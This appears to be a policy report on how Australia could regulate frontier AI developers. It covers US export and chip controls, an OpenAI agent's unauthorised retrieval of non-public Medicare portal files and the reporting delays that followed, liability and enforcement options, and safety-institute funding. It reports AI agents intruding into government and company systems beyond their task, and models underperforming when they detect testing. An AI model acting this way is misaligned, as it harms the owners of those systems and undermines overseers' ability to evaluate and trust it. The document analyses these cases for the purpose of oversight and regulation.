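In the same remarks, Trump played down a Quad initiative on AI that he had signed days earlier. The Quad is a diplomatic group of Australia, India, Japan and the United States. Its foreign ministers agreed the initiative in Atlanta in October, and Trump signed it in Manila in November. It aims to widen access to trusted AI systems across the Indo-Pacific, as part of broader cooperation on technology and critical minerals. Trump called it "fine" and said the United States would take part "on a limited basis", because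 he wanted AI development to stay in the United States.

Reports of the initiative don't describe any guarantee of access to American models or any exemption for Australian projects from measures like the tax, the provisions that would be most valuable to an Australian minister. An Australian official could still cite the initiative when asking for favourable treatment, but the president who signed it began qualifying it within the week.

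The United States can also restrict computer chips. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration would have capped exports of advanced chips country by country, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. The ADM+S Centre notes that allies such as Australia are still not exempt from American chip controls. Most recently, on 16 November 2026, the administration tightened the rules on remote access to advanced American chips. Data centres anywhere in the world will need a US licence before they provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or territories under an American embargo, according to *Trump Threatens "Tremendous Tax" On US Companies Building AI Data Centres Overseas*.

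An Australian business needs American permission under the rule to serve certain customers from a building in Australia, although the rule, as reports describe it, doesn't limit how many chips an Australian company can buy. The administration complains that foreign regulators attach conditions to conduct outside their borders, and it is doing much the same here. Few Australian ministers would object to keeping Chinese AI developers from using these chips, but Washington could use the same kind of condition for purposes they liked less.

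### What these powers do to a safety law

No available source shows the United States cutting off an ally's access to AI in response to an AI law. The June order followed a complaint about a model's safeguards. The request about British testers was meant to secure new models before partners received them. The chip rule was about China, and the tax threat was about China and American voters. A government that dropped a safety rule for fear of a cut-off would be responding to a power that Washington has but is not known to have used for that reason.

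The ability is considerable, though. The US government can issue an order by confidential letter, without a hearing. The June order affected Americans broadly, but a second order may harm the United States much less. The June order applied by nationality, which Anthropic could not check, so the company shut everyone out. An order against Australia alone could be based on location and billing address. Anthropic already blocks its Claude models in China this way, though Chinese users get around the block fairly easily. American customers would notice nothing, and the company would lose only a small share of its business.

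The legal justification would be harder to write, because Commerce would have to explain why an ally's reporting requirement endangered national security, and the regulation on Chinese and Russian military intelligence would help little. The United States would also lose out in practice, since a less capable Australian Signals Directorate is a less useful intelligence partner. Officials who wanted to punish an ally for a safety law could probably find a tool that didn't weaken their own side.

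A cut-off would weaken an ally's defences because government agencies and banks would obey it, but criminals might not. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official, told The Economist that criminals can buy American identities on the black market to open accounts.

Export controls could obstruct a safety law even if the US government did not intend to punish anyone. If Australia required developers to let its officials test a model before release, and an American order forbade giving that model to foreigners, the developer would have to break one country's law or keep the model out of Australia. It could ask the US Commerce Department for a licence, but then an American official would decide whether the Australian safety test took place. A duty to report incidents is much less exposed to this problem, because a company can describe what its model did without giving anyone the model.

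Lori Trahan, the Democrat who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, said the US government should not have withheld Mythos from Five Eyes partners. In June, G7 governments discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the most advanced models. Such a scheme would help Australia defend its networks, but it would also let the United States remove members whose regulations it disliked.

### What the hedges leave in American hands

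Open-weight models offer the strongest protection against a sudden cut-off. Once an agency has downloaded one, a letter to the developer cannot turn it off. American export rules also exempt software already in wide circulation, an exception that fits a model anyone can download far better than it fits Fable 5. The agency would still need processors to run the model, and would probably buy American ones, but its existing machines would keep working.

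The main drawback of open-weight models is that they are less capable. The best are mostly Chinese, and The Economist estimated in June that China was about a year behind the American frontier. If that gap holds, an open model would match the Mythos Preview of April 2026 in about April 2027, when American developers would already have better models. In September Abigail Bradshaw, who heads the Australian Signals Directorate, told a parliamentary inquiry that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were "several leagues ahead" of competitors.

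A hospital could probably summarise patient notes with a model that is a year behind, but a team racing to find a flaw before an attacker does might not manage with one. Kimi K2.7 reproduced the findings in the Amazon report, but Anthropic argued that those tasks were routine, so this does not show that Kimi could replace Mythos on difficult ones. Many agencies would also hesitate to put a Chinese model such as Kimi into sensitive systems, even on machines they controlled.

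Using several suppliers protects against trouble with one company. In June OpenAI was offering a cyber-security model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, to countries still waiting for Mythos, according to Cyber Daily. A government with both contracts would have lost Anthropic's newest models on 12 June but kept OpenAI's. Two weeks later, however, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the US government's request. A second American supplier is therefore much less useful when the US government is worried about what all such models can do than when it is in a dispute with one company.

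Australian officials have put more hope in local computing. Bradshaw said her agency could use the most advanced models available, but its access was "entirely reliant on digital connection with the United States". She wanted companies to host models in Australia. Chris Crozier, the defence department's chief AI officer, told the same hearing that the military could not depend on technology abroad where "someone can have a bad day and turn it off", according to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia* (2026).

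Local hosting would protect Australia against a broken cable or a failure at an American data centre, and it would keep sensitive data in the country, but it would offer less protection from American law. To run Mythos on Australian machines, Anthropic would have to send the weights to Australia, which is much more clearly an export than answering Australian users' questions from the United States. The US Commerce Department could refuse a licence or attach conditions to it. Once the weights had arrived, the model could keep running through a dispute, unless the contract let Anthropic disable it or an American order required the company to do so. Australia would want to settle who could disable the model before it paid for the data centre. It would also stop receiving new versions during a dispute, so a locally hosted model would gradually fall behind, as an open one does.

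The officials wanted influence over AI companies as well as hosting. Cameron Gifford, from the prime minister's department, said that companies training models in Australia would give the government "access and influence", and that police would find it easier to talk to them. That is plausible, since a company with expensive buildings in the country has more reason to cooperate with its government. But an official from the Attorney-General's Department said copyright law was the companies' "key concern". By then the government was considering letting them train on Australian works if they signed deals with a substantial number of rights holders, although it had ruled out a general copyright exception less than a year earlier. Australia's wish for local computing was enough to make it reconsider without any American threat.

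Building its own frontier model would remove more of Australia's dependence, but the country can't "brute force" its way to that capability, as Shen (2026) writes in *Why Australia shouldn't try to build its own AI*. A cheaper arrangement would combine the other three options. Essential services could keep an open model tested and ready, agencies could hold contracts with two American developers, and the military could require local machines. Suppose, for illustration, that losing all American models would cost Australia A$100 million a day without a fallback and A$30 million with one. Over 18 days, the fallback would cut the loss from A$1.8 billion to A$540 million. Ministers with a fallback could take more risk over a safety law.

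The fallback, a year-old open model, would not help the officials enforcing that law, because they would have to test Mythos 5 itself to find out whether it can break into a hospital network.

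## What an Australian law can do about a model trained in the United States

Australian officials have no authority to stop a training run in San Francisco. The government therefore proposes to make a company's right to do business in Australia depend on its conduct abroad as well as in Australia. The OpenAI agent's intrusion into a Medicare statistics portal is a good test of this proposal, because OpenAI ran the agent abroad and had not put the model on sale anywhere.

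### The Medicare portal breach

The agent's task was to research public medical spending, and it ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health-statistics institute. It then retrieved both public and non-public files from a reporting site belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. This happened early on 19 June 2026 in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on almost 100 pages of government emails and messages.

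OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. Its staff found the incident while reviewing old runs, after other OpenAI agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. On 10 September the company emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public. Agency staff saw the email the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

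| Interval | Days | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's discovery | 54 | Closer monitoring of agents while they ran |
| Discovery to the email | 29 | A deadline for telling Australia |
| Email to the prime minister's office | 9 | A better channel, and faster escalation in Canberra |

The direct harm was small. Boston 25 News reported that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and that the information it took has since become public. But the Medicare portal was one of several targets. Information Age reported that OpenAI's agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, in at least five Australian federal and state government websites, and that the company has told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents.

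### What Australia has proposed

The government's announcement of 10 November contains six duties for frontier AI companies. As Piper Alderman lists them, a company would have to:

1. maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment;
2. identify and manage serious risks from its models;
3. allow independent evaluation of the models;
4. notify the Australian government of incidents rapidly;
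5. maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
6. respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". The announcement gives no start date or penalty amounts, and does not specify what counts as an incident or how soon "rapidly" means.

On the same day, the government published 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the breach, but not the review's findings. The prime minister's department, PM&C, led the review, and PM&C's *Terms of Reference* covered whether existing offences, penalties and enforcement were enough to deter incidents of this kind. The government accepted every recommendation, but at least three commit it only to considering or exploring measures. Recommendation 3, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to "consider"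 mandatory, time-bound reporting of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. Recommendation 4 is to explore protections for companies that promptly report incidents and near misses. Recommendation 8 is for departments to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of regulation, a separate "failure to prevent" offence, or both.

A cross-party parliamentary committee wrote to Albanese on 12 October with early advice that included all six duties. Its final report, about seven weeks later, made 46 recommendations, none of which changes the law.

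Whether the duties would have covered a model that nobody in Australia could buy depends on how Parliament words them. The announcement refers to companies that wish to operate in Australia, and OpenAI already does. If Parliament keeps that wording, the duties will cover an unreleased prototype because they cover its developer. If it instead attaches the duties to models on sale in Australia, the law would not have covered the incident that prompted it. *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (Neely, 2026) reports that a September consultation paper had proposed safety conditions for frontier AI training, including incident reporting, which suggests that officials are thinking about conduct before release. But Piper Alderman notes that the government has not decided whether to define a frontier company by computing power, capability, revenue or something else. A revenue test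 would exempt a new laboratory that has a very capable agent but no customers.

### Could the duties have prevented it?

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the breach happened while the model was being evaluated, while CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) places it during training. Australia's first duty covers both stages, but the difference would matter under a law that covered only one.

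The effect this duty would have had is less certain. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said preventing such hacks could be as simple as disconnecting the computer from the internet. That would have worked, but an agent cannot do internet research offline. A more practical control would monitor the agent's online activity and stop it when it strayed from its task. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the committee in October that the company has since added monitoring that lets staff halt training if a model uses the internet in a way it should not.

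If that monitoring had been in place in June, OpenAI might have interrupted the breach, or at least learned of it the same day. But an Australian law passed a year earlier probably would not have required the monitoring. A general duty to maintain security controls lets the company choose the controls, and OpenAI presumably thought its own were adequate. The duty to respond to updated standards is meant to solve this problem by letting the regulator require OpenAI's competitors to apply what OpenAI learned from this breach. It would do more to prevent a second breach than it would have done to prevent this one.

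Independent evaluation could also have come too late, because an evaluator who sees a model shortly before release cannot prevent what it did months earlier. The committee therefore wants embedded evaluators, outside assessors who would work inside a laboratory with "employee-like access" to its systems and activities. An embedded evaluator could have asked in the spring why an agent without the usual safeguards had access to the open internet. The government has not yet described the powers that would determine whether anyone at OpenAI would have had to listen.

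Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that, for laboratories that train abroad, the committee suggests meeting the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. This is probably the only affordable way to monitor a laboratory in California. But it would make an Australian duty depend on American or British officials, and the British have had trouble getting access to models themselves.

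Australia could have prevented this particular intrusion without any power over OpenAI, by running a more secure website. Kwon told the committee that the breach was "not super-sophisticated" and that Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their sites. This was good advice, although it came from the company that broke in. In late September the government ordered departments to urgently review the security of outdated systems. Better defences also work against criminals and foreign intelligence services, which will not follow the Australian AI Standards.

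### Discovery and notice

Ninety-two days passed between the breach and the prime minister's office hearing of it, and for 54 of them OpenAI did not know it had anything to report. A reporting deadline that starts when the company learns of an incident would not have shortened those 54 days.

Such a deadline can discourage a company from looking. Information Age reported that OpenAI's review of its past runs was costing more than US$500,000 a day in early October, as its models searched about 50 petabytes of data on some 7,000 processors. Such a search mainly produces information that reflects badly on OpenAI. The law would therefore need to require companies to monitor their agents and check the records within a set time. The duty to identify and manage serious risks could include this requirement, but only if the drafters say so.

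The 29-day delay between discovery and reporting is easier to fix. Since 2025, Australian law has required many businesses to report a ransom payment to hackers within 72 hours. If the same deadline had applied to AI incidents, OpenAI would have had to report by about 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, would then have known about the breach when he met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who did not mention it, in early September. Kwon later told the committee that Altman had not known, although others in the company had, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*.

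Kwon said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and conceded that it should have given notice with partial information. Companies would have less reason to wait if the law required a short first notice and allowed a full report later. The law should also name one recipient for notices, since some of the delay was on the government's side. The notice about the break-in to a government system went to a tip-off address, where nobody looked at it for about a day and a half, and Services Australia then took four days to investigate and tell the Australian Signals Directorate, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*.

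Earlier notice would have let Services Australia close the hole 26 days sooner, leaving less time for someone with worse intentions to find it. It would not have undone the intrusion, because the agent had taken the files within about an hour. Kwon agreed with the committee that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email. Reports of near misses are useful for the same reason. The agent's failed attempt on the health-statistics institute might not count as a breach, but the government would have learned from a report of it that an AI agent was trying to get into its websites.

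The government also has to make silence more expensive than honesty. Let D be what a company expects disclosure to cost it in bad publicity and penalties, F the fine for concealing an incident, and q the chance that Australia would find out anyway. A company that cares only about money will report if

qF > D

Suppose disclosure would cost a company A$10 million. If the chance of discovery is 5%, the fine has to exceed A$200 million to make reporting worthwhile. If the chance is 50%, a fine above A$20 million is enough. Embedded evaluators and protected whistleblowers would raise the chance of discovery, and protecting companies that report would lower the cost of disclosure.

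Australia already has "limited use" protections, which restrict how regulators can use what a company voluntarily tells cyber-security agencies. The committee would extend them to information that companies have to provide. Regulators could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on what they found. In the Medicare case they might have found very little, because the government first learned of the breach from OpenAI's email. That is a reasonable trade-off for learning about the next breach, but the protection should not cover late reporting. Otherwise a company could report a breach after a year, and the regulator could not use the company's admission of when it found out.

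### Punishing a company for what its model did

OpenAI has faced no penalty in Australia over the breach. The Australian Federal Police said early in November that they had received no formal report of a crime, had not begun an investigation and saw no need for further action at that stage, according to Information Age. It remains unclear whether the breach was illegal. When reporters asked Albanese whether it would have broken the proposed laws, he did not answer directly.

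The main obstacle to a prosecution is proving intent and knowledge, not distance. Australia's federal Criminal Code makes unauthorised access to restricted data an offence, and it covers conduct abroad that has a result in Australia. But a prosecutor has to prove that someone intended the access and knew they had no permission. The lawyer Blaine Hattie said in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) that an AI agent cannot hold intent or knowledge because it has no legal personality. The prosecutor would have to attribute them to the people or company behind the agent, which Hattie thinks would be very difficult if it did something its operator neither directed nor foresaw. The Code also lets a court hold a company responsible if its corporate culture encouraged an offence, but it would be hard to show that OpenAI's culture encouraged break-ins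 at a Medicare website.

The proposed offence would avoid this problem because nobody would have to prove that the company wanted the harm to happen. A company would be guilty if a model it was responsible for developing engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Australia adopted a similar approach to foreign bribery in 2024. A company is now guilty if an associate bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless the company can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. The wording suggested for AI seems to require the prosecutor to prove that the company's precautions were inadequate, which would be harder when the evidence is in San Francisco.

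Whether OpenAI would have been guilty depends on what was reasonable in June 2026. The attack on Hugging Face came a month later, so OpenAI could argue that it had little warning that its agents would behave like this. That argument would be far weaker if the same breach happened in December. The prosecutor would also have to show that retrieving some general statistics, which Albanese called minor, was harmful enough to be a crime.

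Walsh wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable, because the companies are too rich for fines to hurt. But the offence would be a world first, according to Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*, and extradition usually requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries. If no other country has this offence, an American executive could avoid an Australian trial by staying in the United States.

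### Collecting from a foreign company

Australia's best-known attempt to direct an American technology company failed. In April 2024, after a man stabbed a bishop during a service at a Sydney church, eSafety ordered the social media company X to remove posts showing the attack. X blocked them only in Australia, so Australians could still see them by using software that disguised their location. eSafety asked the Federal Court to make X hide the posts from everyone. In May, the judge, Geoffrey Kennett, refused to extend a temporary order requiring this. He held that the "reasonable steps" the law required did not include removing posts worldwide, since this would let Australia decide what people in other countries could see. He also noted expert evidence that an American court would be very unlikely to enforce such an order. eSafety dropped the case in June.

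A duty to report break-ins would not raise the same objection, but a rule on how OpenAI secures its training runs is closer to eSafety's failed order. If Parliament wants such a rule, it should say so expressly, because Kennett had to interpret a general phrase and chose the reading that interfered less with other countries.

eSafety did better in a second dispute with X. In February 2023 it had sent Twitter, as the company then was, a set of compulsory questions about how it dealt with child sexual exploitation. eSafety found the answers inadequate and issued a fine of A$610,500. The company argued that Twitter had since merged into X and that X did not have to answer questions sent to a company that no longer existed. The Federal Court rejected this in October 2024, and X lost its appeal in July 2025. An American company therefore does have to answer an Australian regulator's questions,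 but it took almost two and a half years to settle that point. Frontier developers would replace their models several times in that period.

Whoever wins in an Australian court still has to collect the money. American courts traditionally refuse to enforce another country's fines, and the California law on recognising foreign money judgments, which would matter most for OpenAI and Anthropic, excludes fines and other penalties. The regulator would therefore have to collect its fine in Australia. The California law does cover many judgments for compensation, so if Services Australia sued OpenAI for the cost of cleaning up after the agent and won, it would have a reasonable chance of collecting in San Francisco.

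Australia could start by fining a local subsidiary, but the subsidiary may be a separate legal person with few assets. Parliament could make the parent company liable as well and require it to keep a deposit in Australia. A court can also order Australian customers who owe the company money to pay the government instead. If those customers spend A$600 million a year and pay monthly, they owe about A$50 million at any time. That would cover a moderate fine, but only a small part of one set at a percentage of worldwide revenue.

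Contracts would be quicker, because a government agency would not need an American court's help to withhold payment from a developer that failed to report an incident. But contracts cover only companies that sell to the government.

OpenAI and Anthropic have more to lose over data centres. Both are waiting for Australia to approve large data centres where they have agreed to be the main buyers of computing power, The Straits Times reported. But other companies are developing these sites, so a regulator probably could not seize the buildings to pay OpenAI's fine. It could only threaten to deny permission to build or use them. The July framework for data centres is meant to streamline approvals that now differ between jurisdictions, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026), but its rules concern power and water.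 A company could meet these rules while concealing a break-in, and a court might well object if officials refused a grid connection to punish a company for reporting one late.

The parliamentary committee recommends an infrastructure licence for facilities such as large data centres. Planning approval is usually a single decision, but the government could suspend a licence years later and so keep some influence after construction. The committee has not settled who would need the licence. If only the owner did, suspending it would punish the owner for its tenant's conduct. The committee also wants companies to give Australian security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. This would be one of the stronger powers available because the computers would be in Australia, but it would not cover models trained elsewhere.

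As a last resort, Australia could ban the company from the market by ordering app stores to remove ChatGPT and forbidding local businesses to buy from OpenAI. A ban is more useful as a threat than in practice, because much of the harm would fall on Australian users and the company's agents could still reach Australian websites, just as they could if it had left by choice.

These methods are probably enough to enforce a duty to report. Complying costs little, and neither company would sensibly risk a data centre to avoid sending a notice. The methods are less likely to secure an expensive change to training or payment of a fine in the billions, which a company might fight for years.

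### Why the companies welcome a reporting law

At the committee's hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would welcome a legal duty to report break-ins by their agents. They acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to tell the authorities. Kwon said OpenAI had been trying to work out a standard as it learned of the Australian breaches, and that a law could provide one. He wanted "the representatives of society" to make more of these decisions.

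Kwon's statement is unsurprising, because opposing a duty to disclose would have been very poor politics. He had come to apologise for a break-in at a much-loved public institution, his company needed approval for a data centre, and both companies wanted changes to copyright law. An August survey reported by The Straits Times found that 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity.

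The companies may still have meant what they said. A reporting rule adds little work for a developer that already keeps good records, saves staff from arguing about whether to volunteer embarrassing news, and applies to competitors too. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said his company would notify Australia "within a matter of days, or sooner" and had found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. The promise is relevant because Anthropic's agents have hacked other organisations, but no Australian case has tested it.

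American law does not already require what the two companies endorsed. Companies in the United States have no general duty to disclose dangerous AI behaviour when they discover it, though members of Congress have proposed one. California's frontier safety law, SB 53, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, but it defines these mostly by death, injury or catastrophic risk, and the Medicare breach involved none of them. An Australian copy of that rule would therefore probably not have required OpenAI to tell Australia about the breach. To catch a similar breach, Australia needs a broader definition, which will cost developers more than a copy would.

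The hearing is good evidence that a reporting duty would not drive either company out of Australia. It also makes American retaliation over such a duty somewhat less likely, because the White House would be defending companies that had asked for the rule. The hearing is much weaker evidence about the rest of the November package. The companies spoke five weeks before the government announced a regulator with significant penalties, and supporting a duty to report does not imply supporting embedded evaluators or a new crime. OpenAI could show its sincerity more convincingly if it published a deadline now for notifying foreign governments and kept to it. Kwon said the company had begun notifying affected parties immediately, so it should not find this difficult.

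### Risks that a border cannot stop

OpenAI has customers and building plans in Australia, but the developer of the next agent to break into a government website might have neither, and could then ignore an Australian fine. Similarly, Australia can outlaw what criminals do with an agent they hire abroad, but it usually has to ask another country to arrest them.

Openly released models are even harder to control, because once people have copied the weights, the developer cannot recall them, even if a court orders it to. The British parliamentary committee that called for an AI safety bill in November identified this as a gap in Britain's safeguards, Society for Computers & Law reports. Australia could penalise a company that does business locally for releasing a dangerous model, but the copies would still be in use, as would any stolen weights.

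Some of the worst possible harms would also reach Australia without first involving a computer there. If someone in another country used a model to design a dangerous virus, travellers could bring it in before anyone knew what it was. If a laboratory lost control of a very capable system during training, the consequences might spread well beyond the host country. Safeguards against these harms have to operate where the developer trains and stores the model. The regulator that the British committee wants could enforce a pause in training at a laboratory in London, but in California it would need the company or the American authorities to cooperate.

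That is the argument for an international agreement, which the British committee also wants. Australia's rapid review aimed, more modestly, to inform the country's work with other governments on common standards for reporting safety incidents. Common reporting would help when there is time to act on a warning. A notice within 72 hours gives enough time to fix a flaw like the one in the Medicare portal, but would be little use against an agent that could disable a hospital network in a few hours.

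## The money, staff and access a frontier AI regulator needs

Suppose Australia's law is in force and a developer reports within 72 hours that one of its agents has accessed a government website it was not meant to use. An official then has to judge whether the report is complete and whether the agent could soon do something worse. Few people can make these judgements well, and many of them work for the companies the law would cover.

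### Six jobs

The duties Australia announced in November imply at least six jobs for the government.

| Job | Skills | Computing power | Legal power | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track capabilities | Researchers who can read technical papers | Very little | None | Public models |
| Test models | Machine-learning engineers and specialists in hacking, biology and other dangerous subjects | Moderate | A right to test, or the developer's consent | Models before release, with and without safeguards |
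| Judge safety claims | Experienced evaluators | Little, unless they repeat the tests | Power to demand documents and results | The developer's internal tests and staff |
| Investigate incidents | Cyber-security investigators who understand agents | Enough to search a sample of records | Power to demand records and interviews | Logs, and the model version involved |
| Enforce | Lawyers and investigators | Almost none | Power to fine and seek court orders | The evidence in the case |
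| Respond to emergencies | Duty officers with technical staff on call | Machines ready to reproduce an attack | Power to order a service offline at once | A contact at the developer who answers |

Tracking costs the least, and a few good researchers could do it without any power over OpenAI. But public information mostly covers released models, and the agent in the Medicare breach was a prototype.

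To test a model, evaluators pick a harm, such as hacking into a hospital's network, and build a simulated network where the model can attempt it safely. They let the model try many times, score how far it gets, and compare the scores with those of older models or skilled people. They also need a version of the model without safeguards, because the public version may refuse to attack the network, and they would not learn what it could do once someone bypassed its safeguards.

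The number of attempts matters because an agent may misbehave only occasionally. If it does so in a share p of its runs, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a behaviour occurs in 1% of runs, evaluators have about a 10% chance of seeing it in ten runs and need about 300 runs for a 95% chance. A developer whose agents carry out a million tasks would encounter it about 10,000 times.

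Repeating a test more times does not help if the model can tell it is being tested. Weatherall (2026) notes in *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI* that AI systems in experiments have detected that they were being tested and underperformed. Evaluators therefore also want records of what a model did during ordinary work, which only the developer has.

Judging a safety claim takes more scepticism than computing power. If a company says its filter blocks 99% of attacks, an evaluator should ask who chose the attacks, whether the company tested the version it is about to release, and what result would have stopped the release. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the British parliamentary committee that wants an AI safety bill heard that companies set different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether they have met them.

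An investigation can cost far more than a test. OpenAI's search of its own past runs cost more than US$500,000 a day in October. At about A$1.50 to the US dollar, a search at that rate would use up the average annual budget of Australia's AI Safety Institute in ten days. An Australian regulator could not repeat such a search, so it would have to order the company to do one, specify what to look for and check a sample of the results.

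Responding to emergencies takes enough staff as well as technical skill. Keeping one desk open for all 168 hours of the week requires four or five people on 38-hour weeks, before allowing for leave. The Australian Signals Directorate already runs a 24-hour cyber-security hotline, and adding AI specialists there would make more sense than opening a second emergency desk.

### What Australia has

Australia's AI Safety Institute began as an advisory body. When Tim Ayres, the industry minister, announced it on 25 November 2025, a reporter asked about its budget, and he replied that it "will be funded to do its job properly" (Ayres (2025), in *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*).

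The budget is A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, then A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30. The A$29.8 million figure appears in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *2025 - 2026 Additional Estimates*, a table of budget measures prepared for senators, and in the department's briefing to ministers. Some later accounts incorrectly give A$29.4 million or A$29.9 million.

Dudley-Nicholson reports in *AI on a budget* that the institute was allocated A$3.5 million of its A$29.8 million for its first financial year. That year was almost half over when the money arrived. The remaining A$26.3 million averages about A$8.8 million a year over the next three years. If each employee cost A$200,000 with overheads, that would pay for 44 people, with no money left for other expenses.

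Officials expected recruitment to take several months and to slow over the summer holidays, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2025). They promised that the institute would be able to test frontier models itself by 30 April 2026. The government later released the briefings containing these plans under freedom of information law, with many passages blacked out.

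A February 2026 update divided the institute, a branch of the department, into four teams:

- Emerging AI Risks follows technical developments and harms.
- Technical AI Safety Evaluation tests advanced systems and does related research.
- AI Risk Advisory advises agencies and regulators, and works with the intelligence agencies.
- AI Regulatory Engagement handles requests from the rest of government and tracks whether regulators have acted on known risks.

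Only one of these teams tests models. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources also told ministers that the institute "is not a compliance or enforcement body" and "has no statutory powers".

Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist, heads the institute. She previously led the Royal Australian Air Force's work on AI. At a Senate hearing, the independent senator David Pocock asked why the government had not announced her appointment, and why the institute had so much less money than those in Britain and Canada. Ayres said the government had made a "substantial investment" and that the institute would "get stronger and better over time", as Dudley-Nicholson reports.

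Australia's AI Safety Institute can draw on its partners for some of the skills it needs. Its *About us* page lists the Australian Signals Directorate and CSIRO, the national science agency, as technical partners. The institute has memorandums with frontier developers and has joined other countries in testing how models perform in different languages and whether agents leak data or help with fraud. With CSIRO, it is studying how to make AI systems act on their users' goals.

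The Directorate is probably the most useful partner for testing whether a model can break into a network. But it relies on American intelligence and models, so it has good reason to avoid a dispute with the US government. A regulator that depended on the Directorate's staff could find them reluctant to help with a case against an American developer.

The institute's first publication, in August 2026, was a study of what can go wrong when AI agents from different organisations interact. The department commissioned it from Gradient Institute, an Australian research group, according to GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026). The study addresses a real problem but did not involve testing a frontier model. The institute may have run such tests without publishing them, since a detailed account of how a model hacks a network would help criminals.

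### Separating the testers from the regulator

The National AI Plan left existing regulators in charge of AI risks, with the institute advising them. Officials told ACS that under the November 2026 proposal, the institute would also carry out the independent evaluations and a new regulator would enforce the rules.

The British committee recommends a similar division of responsibilities, in which ministers would decide which risks society should accept, the testing institute would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the rules.

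Keeping the testing institute separate from the regulator probably makes companies more candid. An engineer can discuss a worrying result more freely with a scientist who cannot fine the company, although the company will soon want its lawyers present if the scientist's report can lead to a fine. The regulator also needs some technical staff of its own, or it will have to accept whatever the institute or the developer tells it. In a country short of evaluators, the two offices would compete for the same few people. Australia could reduce this problem by keeping the testing in the institute and lending the institute's staff to the regulator for investigations.

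Parliament would also have to address the institute's lack of statutory powers, because the government now wants it to assess companies that may not want to be assessed. The bill could give the institute a right of access, or let the regulator demand access and appoint the institute to carry out the assessments.

The budget is a bigger mismatch, because the government set it when it had just dropped mandatory rules and wanted an advisory institute. Compulsory evaluation of foreign developers is a much larger job. The Australian parliamentary committee on AI recommended more money for the institute in its final report, *Artificial Intelligence – the Australian way*, according to Piper Alderman.

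### Is Britain's institute 16 times better funded?

Britain's AI Security Institute receives 16 times as much money as Australia's and gets early access to new models as a result, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*. The funding figure is right, but the claim that funding explains the early access is only partly convincing.

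DSIT, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, budgeted £66 million for the institute in 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. Weatherall puts Britain's allocation at about A$460 million. If that refers to the £240 million for the last four of those years, one pound is worth about A$1.92. The comparison over the years that Australia's A$29.8 million covers is then:

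| Period | Britain | Australia | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–26 | A$127 million | A$3.5 million | 36 |
| 2026–27 to 2028–29, average per year | A$115 million | A$8.8 million | 13 |
| All four years | A$472 million | A$29.8 million | 16 |

Britain has about two and a half times as many people as Australia and spends roughly six times as much per person. The two countries' financial years start three months apart, but this hardly affects the comparison.

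Britain is unusual, though. According to Weatherall, Canada has allocated about A$50 million over five years, or about A$10 million a year, and Singapore spends about A$11 million a year. Australia's average of A$7.5 million a year is somewhat lower than either. The comparison with Singapore is less favourable to Australia, because Singapore has less than a quarter of Australia's population.

British funding has built a serious organisation in the AI Security Institute. DSIT reports in its accounts for 2025 to 2026 that the institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models. Its interim director was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and its chief technology officer led OpenAI's governance team. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford.

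British testers have also found problems in American models, such as the "unsanctioned agent behaviour" they reported in Mythos 5, which is the same general kind of failure as the Medicare breach. A government outside the United States can therefore learn something important about an American model if its testers are good and the developer gives them access.

Public testers have needed the developer's permission every time they have tested a model. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, states that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when public testers consider a model less safe than its developer does. A company could therefore disagree with a damning British evaluation and release the model anyway.

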